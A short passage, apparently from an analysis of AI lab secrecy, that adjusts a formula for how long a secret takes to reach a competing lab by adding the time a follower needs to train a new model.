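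Finally, the formula counts only the time before a secret reaches a follower, and assumes that the follower can use it. A company with too few chips or engineers might learn the secret and gain nothing for years, as SMIC's long lag behind TSMC suggests. Even a capable follower has to train a new model. If that takes three months and h is 2, the total rises from 5.8 months with 50 people to 8.4 with five. The lab still gains 2.6 months, but its lead grows by less than half instead of almost doubling.
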